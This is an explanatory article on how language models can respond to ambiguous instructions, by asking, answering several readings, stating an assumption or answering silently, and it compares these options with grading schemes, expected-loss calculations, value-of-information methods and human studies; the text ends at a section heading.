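# Scoring clarifying questions and answers that cover several readings of an instruction

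## What can a model do with an instruction that has two readings?

An instruction to a language model can have more than one reading, or way of understanding it, each with a different correct output. This happens when people leave out details to save time or because they think the context supplies them. The model can ask which reading the user meant, answer several at once, or pick one, with or without saying which. Researchers study these choices mostly in question answering and in text-to-SQL, the task of translating plain-language requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

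*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) calls a question ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. For databases, the test can be mechanical. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) adopts a definition under which a question is ambiguous if at least two queries fit it and return different results from the database at hand. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) narrows the criterion further by instructing the model to answer even a question with several plausible readings, unless the model can reliably give a different answer for one of them.

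Missing detail is a wider and very common problem. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, ran a classifier over 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that more than 23% lacked information important to a good answer. Some of these gaps can't be filled by choosing from a short list of readings. For example, the paper cites the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?", which describes neither the outfit nor the event.

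### Two example instructions

Item 1 is "Total the sales for last month", which a user writes on 15 March. Sales in February came to 120 units, and sales over the past thirty days came to 134. The second half of February falls into both totals, and either period is a perfectly ordinary thing to mean. (Had both totals been 120, the request would not be ambiguous under the database definition, although the words would be the same.)

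Real software uses both readings. *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, treats "last month" as the previous calendar month, while noting that relative time expressions are ambiguous. *Distill-C* (2025), on generating SQL from plain language, treats "last month" the same way but maps "in the last X months" to a window running back from today's date. In *Dashboard Timeframe Syntax*, a thread on the user forum of the monitoring company Dynatrace, a user complains that a dashboard set to "last month" seems to show the past thirty days, and the reply recommends "previous month" instead. Freshworks' help page for its business software, *How do the filters 'In the last 1 Months'*, describes a third reading, which Item 1 leaves out: the "last 1 month" filter covers the whole previous calendar month plus the current month to date.

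Item 2 is "Replace every 'he' with 'they' in this letter". The literal reading covers the letters "he" wherever they appear, even inside other words, so "the" becomes "tthey" and "she" becomes "sthey". Almost nobody means that, and the intended reading covers only the pronoun.

Items 1 and 2 each have two readings, but the items differ in how likely a user is to mean each reading. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that many ambiguous requests have one dominant reading. For example, "She's from Boston" does not normally mean Boston, Georgia. They also found recurring clashes between literal and implied readings. Someone who types "Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?" probably wants the actress's name, though the words could also mean the character's full name. In their hand analysis of 150 examples, such clashes made up 8% of the ambiguities in question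 answering and 56% in natural language inference, where a system judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Ideally, a test would record what share of users intends each reading. Zhang and Choi consider that distribution intractable to collect because it varies with time, place and personal preference. "Both plausible" for item 1 and "almost nobody" for item 2 are therefore judgements rather than measurements, though the second is a safe one.

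### Four responses to item 1

| Response | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Silent answer | "Sales came to 120 units." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean February, or the past thirty days?" |
| Multi-reading answer | "February: 120 units. Past thirty days: 134 units." |
| Stated assumption | "Taking 'last month' to mean February, sales came to 120 units." |

A silent answer adopts one reading without mentioning another. An example is "Sales came to 134 units", where the user can't tell which period the figure covers. A stated assumption contains the same number but includes the period, so a user who wanted the past thirty days can see at once that the number is the wrong one. A "hedged answer" is either a multi-reading answer or a stated assumption, the two responses that give a figure and show which reading it belongs to.

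For item 2, by contrast, the silent answer is the letter with its pronouns changed, and few users would feel anything was missing. A clarifying question would seem obtuse. A multi-reading answer would contain two versions of the letter, one with "tthey" throughout.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that a model can guess the intended reading, enumerate the possible readings, or ask the user which one they meant. They say the best choice depends on context, such as the user's preferences and the medium of the conversation. For instance, a list of readings is awkward on a small screen or over a voice interface, and some users dislike a long back-and-forth.

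An answer that covers several readings can be written as prose or as a list. Saparina and Lapata (2025) give the example of a conversation about the history of Silesia that leads to the question "What other state ruled it?". A prose answer can mention Greater Moravia, the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire in one sentence, but the user must then work out which of them answers the question they meant. Their alternative is a list that pairs each reading with its answer: the predecessor of Bohemia was Greater Moravia, its successor was the early Polish state, and so on.

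An answer in SQL can hardly cover several readings in flowing prose, because each reading needs its own query. For example, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" may apply the budget to both genres or only to the thrillers. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five pairs and suggest that a clarifying question may suit a request with more than five readings.

### Responses that mix the types

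Responses often combine these types. A model can state an assumption and then ask a clarifying question: "Sales came to 120 units in February. Did you want the past thirty days instead?" It can also include both answers in the question, so that the user doesn't need to reply: "Do you mean February (120 units) or the past thirty days (134 units)?"

*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) bases its reference responses on this principle, and their form depends on the number of options. If there are two or three, the response lists each with a short description or answer. If there are four to eight, it lists only the options. If there are more, it asks the user what kind of thing they have in mind. Item 1 has two readings, so its response would list both with their answers.

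Mixing can also take place over several turns. In one strategy that Berant and colleagues tested, the model first asks a clarifying question and then gives an answer that covers several readings. This makes sense when the user's reply rules out some readings but leaves more than one.

A single label per response loses information, because one response can both answer and ask. For this reason, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, recorded separately whether each response refused, answered or asked. Most classification schemes allow only one label. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, sorted the responses of research agents (models that search the web and write long reports) into three mutually exclusive categories: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no awareness that anything is missing. Their instructions to the classifier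 define asking as a question "before or instead of" a full answer, so a full answer that ends with a question doesn't clearly fit any category.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) likewise assigns each response exactly one of seven labels. A response counts as a clarification only if it is under 100 words and contains a single question. A hedge gives several candidate answers that depend on conditions or cases. *It Depends* (2025), by contrast, counts any response with conditional wording, such as "if you meant X", as a hedge, even if it mentions only one possibility.

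The schemes line up with the four types only in part:

| Work | Silent answer | Clarifying question | Multi-reading answer | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berant and colleagues | answer | clarify | multi-answer | no label |
| Herlihy and colleagues | direct response | clarify (up to three questions) or interrogate (more) | hedge | no label |
| Wen and colleagues | unaware | ask | no label | assume |
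| *It Depends* | answer attempt | clarification | hedge | hedge, if the wording is conditional |

Papers differ most in how they classify an answer that states its assumption. A paper may count it as a direct answer, as a hedge or as a separate category, so readers can't compare hedging rates from two papers without checking both definitions.

### Test items and graders

A test item has a prompt, a record of what counts as correct, and a grader, which is the rule, program, model or person that turns a response into a score. The record may contain one gold reading (the reading counted as correct) or a set of acceptable readings. Zhang and Choi write *x* for the request, *Y* for the set of feasible outputs and *y*\* for the gold output, a member of *Y*. For item 1, *Y* is {120, 134}, and *y*\* is 120 if the test's builder chose February.

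That choice may not match what a given user meant. A test that follows the convention in *EHRSQL* would mark 134 as wrong. The user who complained on the Dynatrace forum would agree, but someone used to thirty-day dashboards might not.

Two datasets that record several readings of each request appear throughout this literature. AmbigQA, from 2020, covers 14,042 questions from an existing question-answering collection and pairs each plausible answer with a rewritten question that only that answer fits. More than half of the questions in that collection were ambiguous. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has could refer to the men's team or the women's. Ambrosia, which Saparina and Lapata published in 2024, contains 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 databases. Human annotators wrote out two or three readings of each question, and each reading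 has its own SQL query.

A list of readings depends on who compiled it and who cleaned it. Su and Cardie count about 4.3 readings per ambiguous question in their random sample of AmbigQA, and Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, count 3.2 in theirs. Berant and colleagues considered some AmbigQA readings implausible and kept only the questions on which a language model agreed with the human annotators about ambiguity. This left 2.4 readings per question in their training set and 2.8 in their development set. The samples also differ, so cleaning doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, when a model misses a listed reading, it may sometimes be one that no user would have meant.

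Such a list can become a single test item that holds the full set of answers, as in Saparina and Lapata's work. Dutta and colleagues make one item per reading, which expands 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 items and 1,141 Ambrosia questions into 2,689. Under their method, Item 1 would become two items with identical prompts, one with 120 as the gold answer and one with 134. A model that gives the same silent answer every time can get only one of the two right on its first attempt. To do better, it must find out which reading applies, so the test needs a simulated user, a program that holds the hidden reading and replies to questions.

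Some datasets also include clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with its possible answers and a clarifying question. A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary.

Many graders have none of this to work with. A grader for item 1 might only compare the model's total with 120. The silent answer "Sales came to 120 units" matches. A clarifying question contains no total, so the grader must mark it wrong or leave it out of the count, and neither outcome reflects whether the question was sensible. A multi-reading answer contains both 120 and 134. It fails if the rule demands a single matching figure, but passes under a rule like the one Zhang and Choi use for question answering, which checks only whether the gold answer appears somewhere in the output.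 What such an answer should score is a separate dispute. If the model states its assumption and gives 120, the grader can extract the number and ignore the rest, treating the response as a silent answer. If the model states that it assumed the past thirty days and gives 134, it fails just as a silent 134 does, even though the user could have spotted the mismatch.

The problem is worse for text-to-SQL graders, because they usually run one query and compare its result with that of one gold query. Saparina and Lapata, citing earlier analyses, note that benchmarks often link an ambiguous question to a single query, which leads to failures due to the test item itself. In one study they cite, ambiguity caused more than half of a text-to-SQL system's failures.

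*AbstentionBench* (2025), by contrast, tests whether models hold back when a question does not permit a straightforward answer. Under its grading instructions for ambiguous questions, a response passes if it acknowledges the ambiguity, even if it then answers each possibility, and fails if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer. "Sales came to 120 units" would fail, whichever period the user meant.

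## When is it best to ask, answer both readings, state an assumption or just answer?

When an instruction is ambiguous, an answer that doesn't mention the ambiguity may be wrong, a clarifying question takes the user's time, an answer that covers several readings is longer, and a stated assumption helps only a user who checks it. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, compares such options by expected loss, which is the loss in each possible case multiplied by the probability of that case, summed over all cases. The best option is the one with the smallest expected loss.

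Builders of spoken dialogue systems made this comparison well before language models. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, studied a Swedish system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city and often misheard them. After "I can see a red building", the system could carry on silently, repeat what it had understood ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"), ask "A red building?", or discard the utterance and say "What did you say?" Skantze wrote a cost formula for each option. Repeating what the system had understood works just like stating an assumption. The uncertainty was about which words the user had said, but the calculation is much the same when the uncertainty is about what the words mean.

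### The loss from each response

For an instruction with two readings, the comparison needs seven quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the user means the likelier reading
- *L*, the loss from acting on the wrong reading
- *c*, the cost of a question, including the user's time to reply
- *k*, the cost of a longer answer that covers both readings
- *s*, the cost of reading a stated assumption
- *d*, the chance that the user notices when a stated assumption is wrong
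- *r*, the cost of repairing the mistake once the user has noticed it

An answer that silently assumes the likelier reading is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking a question has a loss of *c*, provided that the user replies truthfully and the reply resolves the ambiguity. An answer that covers several readings has a loss of *k* whichever reading the user meant. Stating an assumption always has a loss of *s*. If the assumption is wrong, the user either notices, with probability *d*, and loses *r*, or misses the error and loses *L*. The total expected loss is therefore *s* + (1 − *p*)(*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

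For item 1, "Total the sales for last month", suppose that 60% of users mean February. Set *L* = 1, so that every other penalty is a fraction of the harm done by a wrong total, and let *c* = 0.15, *k* = 0.10, *s* = 0.01, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3. These values are guesses to show how the comparison works, and nobody has measured them for this request. The table gives the losses, along with three variations.

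| Response | Item 1 on a screen | Item 1 by voice (*k* = 0.5) | Item 2 (*p* = 0.98) | Deletion (*p* = 0.98, *L* = *r* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Clarifying question | 0.15 | **0.15** | 0.15 | **0.15** |
| Multi-reading answer | **0.10** | 0.50 | 0.10 | not available |
| Stated assumption | 0.186 | 0.186 | **0.019** | 0.41 |

On a screen, the best response to item 1 is to give both totals. A second number takes only a moment to read, and the user gets the right one without replying. On a voice device, the user has to listen to both figures and remember which is which. If this extra effort raises *k* to 0.5, asking becomes the best choice.

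These results hold for values of *p* near 0.6. On a screen, the multi-reading answer is best until *p* reaches about 0.80, a stated assumption is best from there to about 0.98, and a silent answer is best above that. A question is never best on a screen, because it scores worse than the multi-reading answer at every value of *p*. By voice, a question is best until *p* reaches about 0.68, followed by a stated assumption and then a silent answer as *p* rises.

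Item 2, "Replace every 'he' with 'they' in this letter", is at the top of that range. If 98% of users mean the pronoun, the loss is 0.02 for a silent answer and 0.019 for a stated assumption, which is practically a tie. The loss for a question would be about eight times as large. The table also understates the loss for a multi-reading answer here, since a second copy of a whole letter surely takes longer to read than a second sales figure.

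A stated assumption beats a silent answer when *s* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*), so its value depends heavily on *d*. In Skantze's data, users of the Swedish system failed to correct it 82% of the time when it repeated something it had misheard, which puts *d* at about 0.18. With that value, a stated assumption in item 1 would lose 0.36, hardly better than a silent answer, and it would be the best response on a screen only for *p* between about 0.90 and 0.92. The test had 16 participants, and Skantze suspects that many of them didn't recognise the short spoken fragments as something to check. A written "Taking 'last month' to mean February" is easier to catch, but a *d* of 0.8 may still be too high for a user who looks only at the number.

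### When the action can't be undone

Now suppose the instruction is "Delete last month's sales records" and the company nearly always works in calendar months, so the model puts the probability that the user means February at 98%. Deleting the wrong records is 20 times as bad as getting a wrong total, and nobody can restore them, so *r* = *L* = 20.

Deleting silently has an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.40, while asking still has a loss of 0.15. Asking is therefore better, even though the model is as confident as it was in item 2. Deleting and stating the assumption has an expected loss of 0.41, which is slightly worse than deleting silently. The user sees the message "I took 'last month' to mean February and deleted those records" only after the deletion, so it prevents no harm and adds a loss of 0.01 for reading it.

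There is no response that covers both readings to compare, because deleting the records for both periods would also erase the first half of March, which a user who meant February wants to keep. If the model listed what it would delete under each reading and waited, it would be asking a longer clarifying question.

If deleted records went to a recycle bin instead, the loss from a repair might be 0.3 again. With *d* = 0.8, stating the assumption would then lose 0.01 + 0.02 × (0.24 + 4) = 0.095, less than asking would. An undo function can therefore make a question unnecessary, as long as users notice the mistake in time.

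Skantze found a similar effect of stakes. A misunderstanding about the user's destination added about 262 syllables to the dialogue on average, whereas recovering a discarded piece of information took about 15. With these averages in the formulas, the system should ask "An ATM?" whenever its confidence is between roughly 47% and 96%. For "I can see a two storey building", which narrows down the user's position very little, asking is not the best option at any level of confidence.

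### Value of information and expected regret

The *value of information* extends the comparison so far from two readings and one possible question to any number of each. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 textbook on statistical decision theory and apply it to language model agents.

Let *b* be the model's belief, meaning a probability for each thing the user might want. The expected utility of an action is its average payoff under that belief, and V(*b*) is the expected utility of the best available action. A question *q* may receive several replies *y*, each of which would change the belief to a new one, *b* given *y*. The value of the question is

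VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) V(*b* given *y*) − V(*b*),

where the sum runs over the possible replies. The first term is how well the model can expect to do if it hears the reply before acting, and the second is how well it can do now. The model should ask the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost *c*, and otherwise act.

For item 1, losses count as negative utilities. If the model can give only silent answers, V(*b*) is −0.40. A truthful reply to a question would raise it to 0, so the question is worth 0.40. Subtracting the 0.15 loss from asking leaves 0.25, so the model should ask. If the model can also give the multi-reading answer, V(*b*) rises to −0.10 and the question is worth only 0.10. That is less than the loss from asking, so the model should not ask. A question's value therefore depends on what the model could do without it, even when the words, readings and probabilities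 stay the same, and leaving hedged answers out of the analysis will lead to too many questions.

*Expected regret* is another way to get the same result. The regret of an action in a given case is how much better the best action for that case would have done, and expected regret is the average over the cases. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues point out in *Act or Clarify?* (2026) that the expected regret of the best available action equals the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty, before subtracting any penalty for asking. No real question can be worth more than this, so the model doesn't need to search for a good question if expected regret is below the penalty for asking.

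Tsvilodub and colleagues' model of conversation closely resembles item 1. A bartender hears "What drinks do you have?" and may list only the soft drinks, only the cocktails, or everything. A short list scores 1 if it matches what the customer wants and 0 if it doesn't, while the full list always scores 1 minus a penalty *k* for its length. The lowest expected regret is then the smaller of 1 − *p* and *k*, which are 0.4 and 0.1 in item 1. In their model, the probability of asking a question rises smoothly with regret instead of jumping at a strict cut-off, and they fitted that curve to choices people made in such scenarios.

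### Estimating the values with a language model

In practice nobody hands the model its probabilities or its payoffs. Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate most of them while the conversation is under way, in five steps:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each candidate for what is true or wanted, such as each possible diagnosis.
2. It proposes a few questions with a closed set of replies, such as yes or no.
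3. For each question and each candidate, it predicts the reply that the user would give if that candidate were the right one. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 shows how likely each reply is.
4. It estimates the probabilities again as though each reply had arrived, which gives the expected utility of acting at that point.
5. The program subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best result is positive, the agent asks that question. Otherwise it acts.

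The method was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, choosing among 15 diagnoses, recommending flights, and shopping online from requests with details removed. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The competing methods asked a fixed number of questions, asked until the model's reported confidence was high enough, told the model to ask when necessary, or never asked.

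The method matched or beat the best-tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest lead, 1.36 points, was on the combined animal and diagnosis task with Gemini and a penalty of 0.05 per question, where it scored 5.01 and asking five fixed questions scored 3.65. The method had no threshold to tune, whereas the competitors were tuned by searching over settings.

The method also did worse than simpler rules in some cases. At a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the method on the combined task, against 14.40 with a plain rule of asking up to 20 questions. When the penalty is that small, asking every question is a good policy. At a penalty of 0.20, Gemini scored −0.96 with the method, whereas never asking scored 0. The second result is more informative because, with correct probabilities, a rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse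 on average than never asking. The shortfall suggests that Gemini overestimated how much its questions would help.

One worked example from the paper shows how stakes are meant to guide the agent. In a diagnosis, the confidence rule stopped at 90% confidence with a wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent still valued another question at 0.70, above the cost of 0.05, so it asked a few more and reached the right answer, constipation. In an animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped at alpaca after eight questions, with only 55% confidence, because another question was worth no more than its cost. On average, though, the method reduced the number of questions in the animal game for only one of two models. At this cost, Gemini asked about 4 questions per game under the method and 11 under the 90% confidence rule, while GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 under the method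 and 8.5 under the rule.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed list of candidates with ones generated by a language model. In their system, REVOIR, the model writes five readings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions and simulates one reply per reading. For each simulated reply, it updates the probability of each reading, drafts a new answer and scores that answer against the readings. Messages carry no penalty up to a word budget, and the penalty rises with length beyond it.

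The first test used 200 held-out questions from CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions. CondAmbigQA draws its questions from AmbigNQ, the data behind AmbigQA. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded each final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the conversation ended with its first answer.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
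|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Same system, rewarded for reducing uncertainty | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Majority vote and best answer from 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model that sees the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

Most of the gain came from the first two questions. The next three or four added only 0.016, which few users would think worth the trouble. Sampling 20 responses and choosing among them scored slightly higher than REVOIR but used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

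In the second test, an agent prepared meals in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than a policy of always asking. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, but asked one-eleventh as many questions.

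REVOIR also allows for the possibility that a user may correct a wrong answer unprompted. In the loss comparison, if users notice every mistake, a silent answer to item 1 loses only (1 − *p*)*r* = 0.12, less than the 0.15 for a question. The experiment showed the same shift towards fewer questions. With one of the larger word budgets, Llama-3.1-8B asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.569. None of the competing methods reduced their questions in this way.

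In a side result with *k* set to zero, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with some reasoning switched on outscored every interactive method, even though it could not ask any questions. Asked "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The grader did not penalise length, so listing several answers was unlikely to lower the score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring favours such answers.

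Both groups of researchers used models that were small or are now dated, so the scores may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Many methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, regardless of what the information is for. They measure uncertainty in bits of *entropy*, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to find the right possibility. A question's *information gain* is the expected drop in entropy from asking it. *CLAIM* (2026) describes one such method. Language models answer the request before and after a simulated clarification, and the program groups the answers by meaning and picks the question that leaves the least entropy.

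However, a model can be uncertain about things that don't affect the task. Suppose that in item 1 the model also doesn't know which of four colleagues will read the sales total, and all four are equally likely. Asking about the colleague would yield 2 bits of information, while asking whether "last month" means February or the past thirty days would yield 0.97 bits when *p* = 0.6. A program that maximises information gain over everything it doesn't know would ask about the colleague first, even though the answer wouldn't change the total.

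*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best question depends on the user's purpose. Someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast, and the model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood is probably better.

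Van Rooy's *Utility, informativity and protocols* shows that a question's value is never negative, and that it is zero only when no answer would change what the agent does. Information gain is a special case of this value. The two measures coincide for a weather forecaster whose only task is to announce probabilities, and whose reward depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the weather that actually occurs, because every reduction in uncertainty then raises the expected reward. A model that has to report a sales total or delete a file isn't rewarded this way, so the two measures can differ.

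An even cruder shortcut is to pick the question with the least predictable answer. *BED-LLM*, a 2025 paper on choosing questions, illustrates the mistake with a program meant to learn someone's taste in films. Replies to a question about ice cream would vary widely but reveal little about that taste. *BED-LLM* therefore subtracts the variation in replies that would remain even if the person's taste in films were known. This gives the true information gain about that taste, but doesn't show whether knowing more about it would improve a recommendation.

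Weighting the gain by importance is a partial remedy. *SAILOR* (2026), which is about recovering the details of optimisation problems from users, multiplies a question's information gain by a factor that runs from 0.5 for an unimportant unknown to 1 for a fully important one. In the sales example, the useless question about the colleague would score 2 × 0.5 = 1 and still come ahead of the question about the period, which would score 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. A factor that started from zero would rank these two correctly, but it would also rule out questions whose importance the program had underestimated.

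*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026), on medical dialogue, compared two ways of choosing a question in the same 2,000 patient situations: by how much it reduced uncertainty, and by how much it reduced the risk linked to the severity of the illness. The two methods chose different questions in 11.4% of the situations. Information gain often picks a sensible question, but the table of REVOIR results suggests that it is a poor guide to when to stop asking. The version rewarded for reducing uncertainty scored only slightly lower, but it asked up to nine questions because there was nearly always some uncertainty left to remove.

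### Where the premises fail

All these calculations assume known probabilities, truthful replies, questions that settle the matter, and costs on one scale.

Accurate probabilities matter most when the stakes are high. In item 1 on a screen, the multi-reading answer is best for any *p* up to 0.80, so a rough estimate is enough. In the deletion example, asking is better than proceeding silently until *p* reaches 0.9925, so the model must distinguish 99% from 99.5%. The estimates in these systems are hardly that precise. REVOIR's language model rates each reading from 0 to 10, and if one reading gets 10 and its only rival gets 1, the first gets a probability of 91%. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where the stakes are higher.

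Replies can be wrong or uninformative. If a user gives the wrong reply with probability *e* and the model follows it, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *eL*. For the deletion, an error rate of 1.25% is enough to cancel the advantage of asking. It seems plausible that one user in eighty would click through a confirmation without reading it. An uninformative reply does less harm, since the model can still use its best guess. If one user in five replies "whatever you think is right", the expected loss from asking in item 1 is 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.23.

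Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested such replies by making the simulated user evasive in 20% of turns, and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. The evasive replies were vague, so the test did not cover false ones. The simulated user also judged some final answers differently from people. People reviewed 18 answers that it had rejected and found 10 satisfactory. They also reviewed 71 that it had accepted and were dissatisfied with 7. Real users would therefore probably correct the model at different moments.

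A single question may not settle which reading the user meant. "Do you mean February, or the past thirty days?" has no option for the user who wants February plus March to date, the third reading found in Freshworks' software. Skantze's users left about a third of correct clarification requests unconfirmed, so the system had to discard information it had interpreted correctly. An instruction can also contain several ambiguities, and three independent two-way ambiguities make eight combinations. If each extra answer carries a penalty of 0.10, covering all eight carries a penalty of 0.70, whereas asking three questions carries one of 0.45. In such a case, asking may be better even on a screen.

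M R and colleagues note that some questions are useful only because of the questions that follow them. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR don't account for this, because both calculate as though the model will act straight after the next reply. They may therefore undervalue a broad opening question such as "What is the report for?"

The hardest part is measuring different harms on one scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues write that there is "no obvious common currency" for a long answer, which wastes time, and a broken door, which may be irreversible. Skantze counted syllables, which had some support in the data, since the length of the dialogue explained 62% of the variation in user satisfaction. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question is presumably more annoying than a first, and a question is more disruptive when the user is busy supervising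 other agents.

A rough estimate of *L* is sometimes enough. With *p* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.15, asking before the deletion is better than not asking whenever *L* is above 7.5, so the choice is the same whether losing the wrong records is 20 or 200 times as bad as getting a wrong total.

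## Which response do people choose and prefer?

The losses in the sales example were guesses, which can be checked against human behaviour. Some researchers have asked people how they would respond to an unclear request, and others have asked which response people would rather get. The results can differ because asking a question helps the asker avoid a mistake but gives the other person the work of replying.

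### How people respond to unclear requests

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the bartender scenario and similar ones with 125 native English speakers. Each scene offered two kinds of thing, such as soft drinks and cocktails, with either two or four options of each kind. Participants read that customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. They chose among four replies: a list of the first kind, a list of the second kind, the full list, or a clarifying question. The shorter lists began with a condition, such as "If you'd like a soft drink, we have...", so they were closer to answers with a stated assumption than to answers with an unstated one.

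The effect of uncertainty depended on how long the full list was. With four options of each kind, uncertainty multiplied the odds of asking a question by about 4.9 (95% credible interval 2.1 to 12). With two of each kind, it made no clear difference to the odds of asking but multiplied the odds of giving the full list by about 7.4 (2.4 to 42). People seem to give the full list instead of asking a question when the list is short. But the intervals are wide, and uncertainty may also have made full lists more common in the scenes with four options of each kind.

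The expected-regret model from the previous section accounts for most of this pattern. As before, the best short list scores *p* on average and the full list scores 1 − *k*, so the expected regret *R* is the smaller of 1 − *p* and *k*. The probability of asking is then

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(*R* − *R*₀))),

where *R*₀ is the regret at which asking is as likely as not, and τ sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. If the bartender doesn't ask, the model picks one of the lists, favouring those with higher average scores.

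Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated all these values from the participants' choices. They found *R*₀ = 0.18 and τ = 3.60, with *p* at 0.83 for a clear preference and 0.51 for an unclear one, and *k* at 0.11 for the shorter full list and 0.32 for the longer one. Putting these averages into the formula gives:

| Scene | Score of best short list | Score of full list | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
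|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each kind, clear preference | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Two of each kind, unclear preference | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four of each kind, clear preference | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four of each kind, unclear preference | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 62% |

With two options of each kind, the full list keeps regret at 0.11 however unsure the bartender is, so greater uncertainty gives no extra reason to ask. With four of each kind, the full list carries a large enough penalty that greater uncertainty does give the bartender more reason to ask.

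Versions of the model that left out either the uncertainty or the penalty for a long list predicted people's choices less well. The full model matched the share of replies that were questions, but it did not predict that when neither kind was more likely, people tended to pick the short list for whichever kind the scene had mentioned last.

The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. After exclusions, 118 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to respond in various ways to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three closed cabinets. Going from no uncertainty to some raised the rating for a clarifying question by 19.9 points (14.8 to 24.9). Going from some uncertainty to more changed it by 0.03 points (−5.0 to 5.2). Ratings for acting straight away fell at both steps, by 25.9 and then 7.9 points.

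A third cabinet lowers the chance of a lucky guess from one half to one third. But someone who already thinks a question is worthwhile when the chance is one half has little reason to change their mind when it is lower.

The seriousness of a mistake had surprisingly little effect. In some scenes the mistake was opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, yet more serious mistakes raised the rating for a question by only 4.5 points (0.4 to 8.5). The loss formulas would predict a much bigger difference. Perhaps people give little thought to the stakes when deciding whether to ask, or perhaps imagined damage doesn't feel serious.

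Participants also gave lower ratings to questions about *which* object the speaker meant than to questions about how or when to act. A similar reluctance appears in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025), which examined 100 text dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, sees the target structure and gives instructions, and another, the builder, places the blocks. Clarifying questions appeared in 77% of the dialogues, but they were mostly about missing details such as the colour or orientation of blocks. Experts had marked 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game world, such as "the red end", and the human builders didn't directly question any of them.

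Builders often acted first and then checked with "like that?" One builder misunderstood "the previous one", put blocks in the wrong place, and fixed them when the architect objected. Acting first makes sense under the loss comparison, because a misplaced block is easy to move and the architect is likely to notice it.

Language models that received the same dialogues asked about the ambiguous phrases more often. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in 5 of the 16 cases and DeepSeek-R1 8B in 3, while Llama 2 13B asked none without extra prompting to reason step by step. However, the builder's prompt included the rule that the models "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, so the result doesn't show what they would do without that rule. The models are also old, and a single person judged which questions were relevant. Madge and colleagues did not test whether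 the additional questions would have saved any work.

### What people say they would rather receive

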